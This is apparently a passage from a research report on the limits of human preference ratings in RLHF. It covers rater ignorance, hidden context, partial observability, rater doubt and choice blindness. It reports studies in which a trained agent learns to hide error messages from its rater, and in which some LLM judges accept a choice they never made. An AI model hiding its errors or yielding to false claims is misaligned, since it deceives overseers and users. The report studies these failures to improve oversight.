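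Making the correct answer far more valuable doesn't help either. Suppose B would poison the user, so every informed rater chooses A. The share choosing A is then $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.27$, or 49%, and A still loses. The uninformed raters cannot see the danger, so its size doesn't affect their votes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives a similar example. One kind of action is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Another is worth 10 when the evaluator recognises its value, which happens 40% of the time, and seems worth 0 otherwise. The first kind wins most comparisons, although the second scores 4 on average.

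The reliability model above cannot represent this. Any positive $b$ shrinks or stretches a score gap without reversing it. A rater with low reliability would therefore be nearly indifferent between the two answers, but the uninformed raters in this example clearly prefer the wrong one. With a negative $b$, the model would reverse the gap, but it would also predict that these raters choose the worse answer when the better one is both more accurate and better written, which they wouldn't.

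If the caveats were truthful, the developer could solve the problem by fitting the two groups separately, which would show a gap of +1 among informed raters and −1 among uninformed ones. The uninformed ratings measure style alone, so subtracting their gap from the informed raters' gap gives +2, the value of correctness. This works only if both groups value style equally, but it shows why deleting the uninformed ratings could discard useful information.

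### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study a more general form of the problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity, mood and instructions fit this definition, as does whether the rater understood the answer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) adds people's beliefs about what an AI agent can do. In a human study, changing these beliefs changed which of the agent's behaviours people preferred.

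Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs and a model that can assign any score to any answer. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context affects every answer independently and in the same way, and a further technical condition holds. This is roughly why plain guessing left the order intact. Substitution doesn't affect every answer in the same way, because raters' ignorance hurts accurate but clumsy answers and helps polished but inaccurate ones.

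Their example is a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority need the information badly. The majority's mild preference wins the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Averaging how much each user gains or loses would have kept it in. But no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee the ranking by average value, because even unlimited comparisons don't contain enough information to determine it.

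In the Pell Grant case, high-income and low-income users both know what they want, so an average of their interests is a reasonable target. Averaging informed and uninformed raters is much harder to defend. In the example above, it gives $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4$, which still favours the wrong answer. A developer who asked raters for numerical scores and averaged them would make the same mistake. The developer wants the informed raters' view, and getting it requires knowing who they are.

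Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied hidden context in Anthropic's public dataset, in which some raters had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model scored an answer produced by a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a chatbot's safety training) above a safe answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness data did so for 52.4% of the jailbreak prompts, and one trained only on the harmlessness data did so for 3.7%. A model trained on both, with no record of which instructions each rater had followed, did so for 25.1%.

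They then trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that something missing from the input is affecting the ratings. In one version, the prompt and answer explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. Another version preferred the jailbroken answer for 32.1% of prompts, more than the ordinary model did. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the figure fell to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. A developer can therefore detect some hidden context without having recorded it, but a person still has to find out why the raters' judgements vary.

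### Choices based on part of what happened

AI agents carry out tasks with software, and their raters may see only part of that work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when training ignores this. Its model of the rater keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each run's true value with its expected value given what the rater saw and believes.

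In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install graphics drivers and another software package, and the rater reads a log of the session. The agent can add a short command that hides error messages. Suppose, with invented values, that a failed installation is worth −5 and leaving the package alone is worth 0. A rater who sees an error message values the run at −5. A rater who sees no message might think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried, and so value the run at −0.5. If the installation fails in two runs and the agent hides the error in only one, the rater prefers that run about 99% of the time, so the agent learns to hide its errors. Their simulated agent stopped hiding errors when the rater was suspicious enough of a log with no error messages.

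A suspicious rater can also reward the wrong behaviour. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message by default, and a rater who distrusts silence rewards the agent for printing a long log that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues call the behaviour in the first example deceptive inflation and the behaviour in the second overjustification. They prove that when the same events always produce the same observations, an agent that is optimal under standard RLHF but not truly optimal must show at least one of these behaviours relative to a truly optimal agent that RLHF would not favour.

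A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could build them into the training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated settings. Standard training found the best action in none of them, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, though one of those successes was luck. Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the beliefs, some uncertainty about the rater's preferences can remain. In the driver example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent added the command that hides errors, so the developer cannot learn from any rating how much worse the rater would consider the version with the command.

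Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the idea to raters who can see everything but aren't competent to judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof they can't follow. *RLHS* (2025) makes a related argument about raters who can't predict where an AI's behaviour will lead. Lang and Forré propose treating the feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. In an early experiment they cite, people praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Someone who knew about the mistake could conclude that these people value grasping, and reward actual grasps from then on.

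In the substitution example, the accurate answer's features are +2 for correctness and −1 for style, but the uninformed rater believes they are 0 and −1. The developer could learn roughly this from a comment such as "I could only judge the writing." But caveats can do little when every rater is uninformed. If nobody perceives a difference in correctness, raters make the same choices however much they care about it. Their caveats would warn the developer that the ratings contain no information about correctness, but the developer still wouldn't learn which answer is correct.

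### Three causes of an even split

When raters split 50/50 between two answers, the Bradley-Terry gap between the answers' scores is zero. That is the right gap if the answers are equally good. If the public is divided, zero describes nobody's opinion, and if the raters were guessing, the true gap could be anything.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much such data leave open. They describe each comparison with three quantities:

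- The overall lean $\mu$ runs from −1 to 1, and the share choosing A is $(1+\mu)/2$.
- The non-binary share $\alpha$ is how often raters would have declined to pick a winner if the form had allowed it, whether because of a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare.
- Lasting disagreement $\tau$ is the variance between raters in their own average leanings. It is zero if all raters lean the same way to the same degree, and 1 if half of them would always choose A and half would always choose B.

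They assume that raters who would rather not choose flip a fair coin when the form makes them. Anonymous forced choices then reveal $\mu$ and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any values, zero or above, that satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

The pooled accuracy of 70% in the noise example corresponds to $\mu = 0.4$, so $\alpha$ could be as high as 0.6 and $\tau$ as high as 0.84. Every rater might choose A seven times out of ten, or 70% of raters might always choose A and 30% always choose B, or 40% might firmly prefer A while the other 60% have no preference and flip a coin. The recorded choices look the same in each case, however many the developer collects. If two situations produce the same choice frequencies, a test that tries to tell them apart from the choices alone must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

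Extra data can separate some of the possibilities. Asking the same rater twice reveals lasting disagreement between raters, because the rate at which two different raters disagree exceeds the rate at which one rater disagrees with themselves by exactly $\tau/2$. Letting raters abstain reveals $\alpha$. Saravanan and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with three possible responses: averaging out noise, personalising the answers, and asking for more information or abstaining. A rule based on forced choices alone picked the right response at a rate close to chance. Only the combination of repeated questions and abstentions identified all three reliably. The researchers generated the data from their own proofs, so the result confirms the mathematics but is little evidence of how often each situation arises in practice.

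The repeated questions don't have to be identical. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that most practical learning methods cannot use anonymous data to estimate how much preferences vary between people, but that linking pairs of judgements by the same person is enough. A rater identifier, like the one in OpenAI's summarisation dataset, allows such links.

Neither addition separates a tie from ignorance, as this table of idealised cases shows. It assumes that ignorant raters guess at random.

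| Cause of the 50/50 split | Same rater, asked again | With a "can't choose" button | What a rater might write | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Switches half the time | Everyone presses it | "These are equally good." | Accept either answer |
| Divided public | Gives the same answer | Nobody presses it | "I prefer bluntness." | Personalise, or choose a policy |
| Ignorance | Switches half the time | Everyone presses it | "I can't follow either proof." | Ask someone who knows the subject |

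Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ lumps together ties, refusals and incomparable answers, and that separating them requires more response options. Christiano and colleagues' contractors had separate buttons for "equally good" and "unable to compare", which would distinguish the first row from the third. Raters can also make this distinction in a written caveat, where they can add which expert to ask.

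Raters' ignorance can also be mistaken for divided public opinion. If half of the uninformed raters always pick the longer answer and half always pick the shorter one, each will choose the same way when asked again, and $\tau$ will be high. A developer might then personalise answers about drug interactions to suit people's taste in length. Saravanan and colleagues warn that $\tau$ measures stable differences of any kind, including different readings of the task, so a high $\tau$ doesn't show that people's values differ.

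### When a caveat adds nothing

All of these arguments depend on the caveat containing something the developer couldn't work out from the prompt and the answers. Suppose raters guess on every pharmacology question and are well informed on every cookery question. A large enough reward model with enough data can learn this from the choices. It will fit gaps near zero in pharmacology and 2.20 in cookery. The average label will then be worth 0.27 bits with or without the caveats, so leaving them out causes no loss from noise.

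Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer and Marginalize*, state the general condition. They study privileged information, meaning information that is available during training but not when the model is in use. A caveat is an example, since no rater comments on the new answers that a reward model scores. Write $X$ for the prompt and answers, $L$ for the rater's choice and $C$ for the caveat. The caveat reduces uncertainty about the choice only if

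$$I(L; C \mid X) > 0$$

that is, if raters with and without the caveat choose differently on the same pair of answers. If this quantity is zero, the caveat adds nothing to the prediction of raters' choices.

Some kinds of caveat come closer to that limit than others. If a prompt is ambiguous or two answers are nearly identical, that is true for every rater, and a model may be able to recognise it. But a prompt cannot show that a particular rater ran out of time or never studied pharmacology. A rater identifier might reveal a lasting lack of expertise over many comparisons, but not a fact-check the rater skipped on one of them.

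Collier and colleagues tested a case much like the noise example. They randomized 30% of the labels in a synthetic dataset and gave one of two small neural networks a marker showing which labels were random. In the classification version, a predictor built on what that network learned agreed with the ideal predictor 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the network without the marker. Neither predictor used the marker on new data.

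*When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier et al., 2023) reports larger tests on images labelled by people. In one dataset, about 40% of the labels were wrong, and ordinary training reached 80.6% accuracy. Adding records of who had labelled the images and how long they took made little difference to two of the methods tested (80.5% and 82.0%), perhaps because the dataset gave only averages over batches of images. Marking each wrong label raised the same methods to 87.9% and 91.2%. Giving them the label itself as privileged information lowered them to 48.9% and 22.6%, because the models learned to copy the label and ignored the picture.

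The results suggest that a note on each comparison is more useful than a general description of the raters, although image labels aren't preferences and no rater can mark their own errors perfectly. They also suggest that the note's wording matters. "No medical background" marks a label as doubtful, whereas "A reads better" reveals the label itself, so a model trained with that note could learn to copy the label from it instead of comparing the answers.

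The condition on $I(L; C \mid X)$ concerns predicting raters' choices, though, which is different from identifying good answers. Suppose every rater of every pharmacology question is uninformed and judges only the style. The caveat is then completely predictable, and a reward model can learn exactly how often raters choose the tidier answer. It will still give the tidier answer the higher score, because nothing in the choices shows that the raters were ignoring correctness. A larger model trained on more of these choices would only reproduce the preference for tidiness more accurately. The developer needs information from outside the choices, such as a pharmacist's ratings, a record of the raters' qualifications, or the raters' own comments that they had no medical training.

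## Do raters' stated doubts predict unreliable ratings?

Raters' comments about their own limits help a developer only if the comments are accurate. If they are, a rater who writes "not my field" should be less reliable on that comparison than on others. Nobody appears to have tested this on written caveats in preference data. The closest studies of preference data look at confidence scores, disagreement between raters, or raters who change their minds. Researchers have tested stated doubt more directly on forecasts, visual tasks and simple labelling jobs, where they can check the answers.

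### Confidence scores on summaries

The closest match to raters' stated doubts is the nine-point confidence scale from OpenAI's summarisation project. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, and the researchers sometimes did the task themselves to see how often each rater agreed with them. The researchers then found the confidence level above which they expected 80% agreement from each rater. They needed a separate cut-off for each person, presumably because a 7 from one rater could mean the same as a 9 from another.

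Estimated agreement with the researchers was 73% across all the training data, so the ratings below the cut-offs must have agreed less often. OpenAI did not publish how many ratings fell below the cut-offs. If half did, those ratings would have agreed about 66% of the time. If we treat agreement as accuracy, the formula for information per label gives 0.28 bits at 80% and 0.08 bits at 66%. A doubtful label would then carry roughly a quarter as much information as a confident one.

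This fits OpenAI's decision to keep the less confident labels, which improved the reward model, though less than the confident ones did. Dropping the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not help. OpenAI gave no accuracy figures for these results, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The researchers were also an imperfect standard for judging the raters. On one set of comparisons, they agreed with each other only 73% of the time and with the raters 77% of the time. They agreed with each other about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons first.

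The advice to keep doubtful labels would be risky to apply in medicine or law. Most people can judge a summary of a Reddit post, so a doubtful rating there probably means the summaries were close in quality. Doubtful ratings of medical answers may instead come from raters who judged only the style, and those ratings can reverse the order of the scores.

### Disagreement between raters

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) sorted the same OpenAI dataset by how much raters agreed. Raters split 11 to 11 on a pair of summaries about a road trip, while all 22 chose the same summary from a pair about dating a married man.

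They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one chosen at random. They trained a reward model on each and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The set with a spread of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set produced the least accurate. Summarisers trained with these two reward models also scored highest and lowest, respectively, on ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary.

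Gooding and Mansoor's explanation is that raters agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and a reward model can learn to spot such cases from superficial features. Closer pairs teach it finer distinctions. This is plausible, but the spread did not improve everything. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1:

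| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

So the reward model with the best overall accuracy was much worse than the high-agreement one at tracking whether a summary was factually correct. Its overall accuracy may also be partly due to the test set, which was a random sample and so probably resembled the spread more than either extreme.

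A split vote is different from a stated doubt, because raters can disagree while certain or agree while unsure. The 22 raters who split over the road trip could all have been certain, and all 22 could have been unsure about the married man and still chosen the same summary. The dataset has confidence numbers that might show how sure they were, but Gooding and Mansoor sorted the comparisons by votes. Their results do support OpenAI's finding in one respect, since they suggest that a developer who removes every difficult comparison may lose something useful.

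### Asking the same person twice

Another way to check a rating is to ask the rater again. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 repeats (68%) without seeing their earlier choices.

Suppose each choice matches a person's stable preference with probability $a$, and ignore ties. Two choices then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, so 68% agreement corresponds to $a = 0.8$. The 58.6% agreement for slight preferences gives about 0.71, and the 73.9% agreement for strong ones gives about 0.85. By this estimate, even the discarded slight preferences contain a fair amount of information.

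The estimate is rough because the sample is tiny. Even if the 75 repeats were independent, the 95% interval for the gap between strong and slight preferences would run from about −7 to 37 percentage points. The scoring also favours strong preferences. If a participant's rating shifts one step towards the other answer, "much better" becomes "slightly better", which still counts as a match, but "slightly better" becomes a tie, which doesn't.

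The participants also reported preference strength, not confidence, so the result is only indirect evidence about doubt.

### A slider for hesitation

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports the largest gains from recording doubt. Raters set two sliders for each answer, one for support ($\mu$) and one for opposition ($\nu$), which together could not exceed 100%. The remainder, $\pi = 1 - \mu - \nu$, is the "hesitation degree", so 30% support and 20% opposition give a hesitation of 50%.

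Fifteen professional annotators worked in three groups of five. One group made plain choices, one used a five-point scale and one used the sliders. Reward models trained on their ratings were 74.2%, 75.8% and 78.9% accurate, respectively. Chatbots trained with those reward models beat a baseline 62.3%, 65.1% and 69.9% of the time. Du also reports a correlation of −0.73 between average hesitation and annotation quality, but this isn't strong evidence that doubt predicts bad ratings because Du didn't measure quality independently.

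But the quality score includes hesitation:

$$\text{Quality} = \alpha(1-\pi) + \beta \cdot \text{Clarity} + \gamma \cdot \text{Consistency}$$

The first term by definition falls as hesitation rises. Clarity is the average of $|\mu - \nu|$, which cannot exceed $\mu + \nu$, or $1 - \pi$. High hesitation therefore limits clarity too. Elsewhere in the paper, Du measures consistency by the variance of the hesitation degrees. A negative correlation would probably appear even if the raters had moved the sliders at random.

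The agreement figures have a similar problem. Du reports average agreement of 0.67 for plain choices and 0.79 for the sliders. As printed, the formula for slider agreement sums the distances between all pairs of raters and divides by twice the number of pairs. Two raters at opposite extremes would therefore score 0.5, though a measure of agreement should give them zero. If the measure used for plain choices can go below 0.5, the two figures aren't comparable.

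The chatbot results don't depend on these formulas, but they are hard to interpret. A different group of five people used each method, so a couple of unusually careful raters in the slider group could account for much of the gain. Du gives no error bars and doesn't name the model that was trained. Du also reports that setting four sliders took less time than making one choice (38.1 seconds against 45.2), and attributes this to the relief of not having to force a decision. That may be right, but the result is surprising and the groups were small.

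The remainder also may not measure doubt. A rater who is certain that an answer is mediocre might give it little support and little opposition, and so appear very hesitant. The design does not justify the large gains Du reports, and a question that asked raters how sure they were would be easier to interpret.

### Answers without opinions

A rater may have no preference to be unsure about. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The person has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference datasets also contain non-attitudes. It distinguishes them from constructed preferences, which people form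 on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference carries some information about what a person values.

They looked for both in two datasets. In PRISM, they searched for people who had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and classified them by hand: 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 signs of confusion about the task, and 1 real but unsettled opinion. One participant scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

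These 44 cases show that non-attitudes probably exist in PRISM, but not how common they are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases for being inconsistent. Their wider counts don't show this either, because the main results put the share of inconsistent pairs in PRISM at 19.9%, while an appendix gives 54.9% at the same similarity threshold. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts, many of them deliberately borderline, from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings within three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding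 a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that raters may lack the expertise to judge technical requests like these, and a caveat could record that.

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by over 13 points, but the appendix supports smaller effects.

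Both figures depend on how much each person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, relative to that person's random baseline. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If the two groups are the same size, removing one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The flipped labels come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. The result changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when raters were drawn only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they were drawn only from the inconsistent half. The published 18.6% appears to add these together (28 of 150 is 18.7%), although only the 17 are an effect of filtering out inconsistent raters.

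Even 11.3% is a sizeable effect, but careful raters can appear inconsistent on this measure. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about self-harm a score near 90, while another gives 20 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods. The second rater may look less consistent, because their scores vary more within the theme, despite reading more closely. This could also explain part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by this measure would improve a reward model.

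These tests all measure inconsistency rather than stated doubt. The person who scored the greeting at 10 and later at 100 might have felt sure both times. A rater can also be consistently wrong, for example by always reading "helpful" as "friendly". Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so a developer could not use them to screen raters in advance and might want to hear from raters directly.

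Ghafouri and colleagues cite surveys in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of responses. They recommend giving raters an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, not penalising its use, and treating heavy use as a sign of ambiguous items or unclear criteria. WebGPT's researchers removed their flags for bad questions because raters seemed to overuse them, but they might have learned something about their questions or criteria from the overuse.

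### Forecasters who hedge

Forecasting allows a stricter test, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) analysed 55,099 forecasts with written explanations, made by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a website where people estimate the probability of political events. It ranked the forecasters by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

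The best 500 forecasters expressed uncertainty in a larger share of their statements than the worst 500 did. If the same were true of preference raters, a developer who dropped those who expressed the most doubt would lose some of the best raters.

Zong and colleagues found the reverse when they compared forecasts by the same person, with the more accurate forecasts containing fewer uncertain statements. They used 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings, and measured each error against that analyst's usual error. They tentatively suggest that skilled people express more uncertainty in general, but that anyone is more likely to be right when they feel surer than usual. Analysts who hedged more did tend to have smaller errors (a correlation of −0.24), but 19 people are too few to establish that relationship.

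In an invented example, Ana and Ben each rate 100 pairs of answers. Ana is a pharmacist who often notes doubts. Ben knows little about drugs but rarely says so.

| | Right, with a caveat | Right, without a caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 32 of 40 (80%) | 57 of 60 (95%) |
| Ben | 5 of 10 (50%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Both together | 37 of 50 (74%) | 111 of 150 (74%) |

Each person's caveats predict their mistakes, but a developer who pools the ratings would conclude that caveats predict nothing. Ana's doubtful ratings are more accurate than Ben's confident ones. A developer would need to compare the ratings each rater gave with caveats to those they gave without, much as OpenAI set a separate confidence cut-off for each rater.

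Text can be informative even when the developer knows little about the writer. Zong and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the best 500 forecasters from the worst 500 using only their explanations, and the classifiers were right about 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When one model ranked people by their first explanation alone, 67 of its top 100 were in the better half of forecasters, compared with 62 when the ranking used the accuracy of their first forecast. It was harder to tell an analyst's accurate notes from the same analyst's inaccurate ones, and the best classifiers were right 64% to 71% of the time. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) also reports that justifications helped to combine many people's forecasts without any information about the forecasters.

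These explanations are mostly rationales. Phrases that marked good forecasters included "it seems unlikely" and "it is likely", which express uncertainty about an event rather than a limit of the person, such as "I have never studied pharmacology". Good forecasters also wrote more, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks per explanation against 47, so a classifier may be detecting effort as well as doubt. Raters who write one hurried sentence per comparison would give it less text to analyze.

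### Pairs who compare confidence

*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people can use each other's confidence. Two people watched two brief displays of six striped patches, and each decided which display contained a patch with a slightly different contrast. If they disagreed, they talked and settled on a joint answer. Pairs did better than their better member alone when the two had similar eyesight for the task, and worse when their eyesight was very different.

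The model that Bahrami and colleagues fitted explains both results. It assumes that people tell each other how strong their impression is, relative to the noise in their own perception. If their sensitivities to the contrast are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the sensitivity of the pair is

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

With sensitivities of 1 and 0.9, the pair reaches 1.34 and beats both members. With 1 and 0.3, it reaches only 0.92, which is worse than the better member alone. The pair matches its better member when the weaker one has $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 41%, of the better one's sensitivity. Below that, giving equal weight to equally confident statements hurts the pair more than a second observer helps. A developer who gave a novice's "fairly sure" the same weight as a pharmacist's would make the same mistake.

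Raters usually work alone, so a test without conversation is more relevant to them. *Does interaction matter?* compared discussion with a rule that takes the more confident person's answer. The rule was as accurate as discussion when the two people were about equally reliable, and less accurate when they weren't. People who talked could judge how credible the other's confidence was. A developer reading two isolated comments has less information for judging this, particularly since, as *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes, the same words or number can mean very different things from different people. Conversation helps with this too. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes earlier work in which pairs came to use similar language for confidence over time, and the pairs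 whose language matched more closely gained more accuracy.

A more serious problem is that many people can be confident in the same wrong answer. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) argues that people choosing between two answers are more confident in the one most people choose, whether or not it is correct. Koriat paired people's separate answers and took the more confident answer from each pair. This was more accurate than the better member of the pair on questions that most people got right, but less accurate on questions that most people got wrong.

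The ibuprofen comparison could easily be a question of the second kind. Ibuprofen is familiar and answer A is clear, so many people without medical training might choose A without any doubt. They would write no caveat because they wouldn't know there was anything to check. A developer can't count on raters being as self-aware as the invented one who wrote "No medical background". A caveat can be good evidence that a rating is weak, but the absence of one is much poorer evidence that a rating is sound.

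### Crowd workers who can say "unsure"

Researchers who study crowdsourcing, in which many people do small paid tasks online, have tested the simplest form of stated doubt. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) cites experiments from the previous year in which letting workers answer "unsure" improved the quality of the labels. It also calculates when the option saves money. It doesn't always, because a developer has to pay for honest "unsure" responses too, and each one leaves an item without a label.

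*Millionaire* (2018) found that workers labelling speech clips gave very few wrong answers when they could skip, but mainly because most of them skipped the difficult clips and answered a few easy ones. The developer then gets accurate labels for clips that hardly needed a person and few labels for the difficult ones. Offering unsure workers a hint produced more correct answers.

If preference raters behaved similarly, skipping would remove many of the close or technical comparisons that are most useful for training a reward model. Asking for a rating and a caveat together would avoid those gaps, but workers paid per task have little reason to stop and admit ignorance. OpenAI paid its summarisation raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished, which at least removed the reward for rushing.

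*Double or Nothing* (2014) proposes a stronger incentive. The developer mixes in some questions with known answers and bases a bonus on those. In the simplest version, each correct answer doubles the bonus, each skip leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. If a worker's chance of being right is $p$, answering multiplies the expected bonus by $2p$, so it raises the expected bonus only when $p$ is above one half. If a correct answer multiplied the bonus by 1.25 instead, the threshold would be 80%.

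That works for the paper's example, "Is this the Golden Gate Bridge?", because the developer can find out the answer. For most preference comparisons, the developer would have to pay experts for the known answers. Using the majority's choice would be cheaper, but on the ibuprofen question the developer could end up paying the novices for picking answer A and taking away the pharmacist's entire bonus.

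## Can raters' written accounts of their own judgements be trusted?

Even a rater with every incentive to be honest may be wrong about how they made a choice. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked to explain a choice, people name a cause that seems likely, and they are right when it happens to be the real one. In one experiment, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position. A rater who favours whichever answer comes first would probably not mention order either, and might cite clarity instead.

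Most of the written justifications in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference echoed the guidelines. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain a judgement fairly accurately when they have learned explicit rules for making it, as university admissions officers have. But they took this as a sign that people remember the rules, not that they can observe themselves applying them. So a rater who writes "more complete" may have weighed completeness, or may only remember that the guidelines ask for it.

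### Reasons for choices nobody made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested people's explanations with a card trick. The researchers asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at once, and 26% by the most generous count. Their reasons for the swapped faces were as detailed and confident as their reasons for real choices. The researchers call this choice blindness.

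Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with AI answers. Fifty people from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference dataset. After ten of the choices, they saw a new page with a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. On four of those ten pages, the answer was the one they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and didn't show the other answer.

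Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% interval: 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. Their justifications for the undetected swaps resembled the genuine ones in length and timing, so a developer couldn't use either to pick them out. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the brightness of Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

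Wu sorted the justifications by which answer they described:

| Kind | Number of swaps | What the participant described | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 18 (9%) | The swap | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Recalled | 69 (34.5%) | The answer they had chosen | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Accepted | 42 (21%) | The answer on the page | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
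| Generic | 71 (35.5%) | Neither in particular | "Good response. I like it" |

Only the accepted justifications, about a fifth of the total, are clearly reasons that people made up for a choice they hadn't made, so the 91% figure is not the share of false reasons. The recalled justifications fit the original choice, even though the screen showed a different answer. Of the 111 undetected cases in which the justification pointed to one answer or the other, 62% pointed to the one the person had chosen.

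Nobody swaps answers in ordinary rating work, and many rating sites keep both answers visible while the rater writes. The experiment therefore shows that people can write a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make, but not how often their reasons for real choices are wrong. The study is also small and has a single author. Language models sorted the justifications, with a manual check, and a later audit of the accepted group changed 13 classifications, which is a lot for a group of 42.

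Wu also tried a version on fifteen language models acting as judges. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu replied as if it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When the first reply gave no reasons for the choice, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although only four of the fifteen models became significantly worse. The models gave in far more often when Wu described their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, with the median model doing so 91% of the time. All fifteen are much less capable than the models of late 2026, but a developer who had replaced human raters with them would still have had the same problem.

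### Reversed labels

The second half of Wu's paper measures how much wrong labels damage a reward model. It is less closely connected to the first half than it appears, because the swaps came after the participants had chosen, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how many recorded choices are wrong. To create wrong labels, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs, then trained two reward models on the result, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

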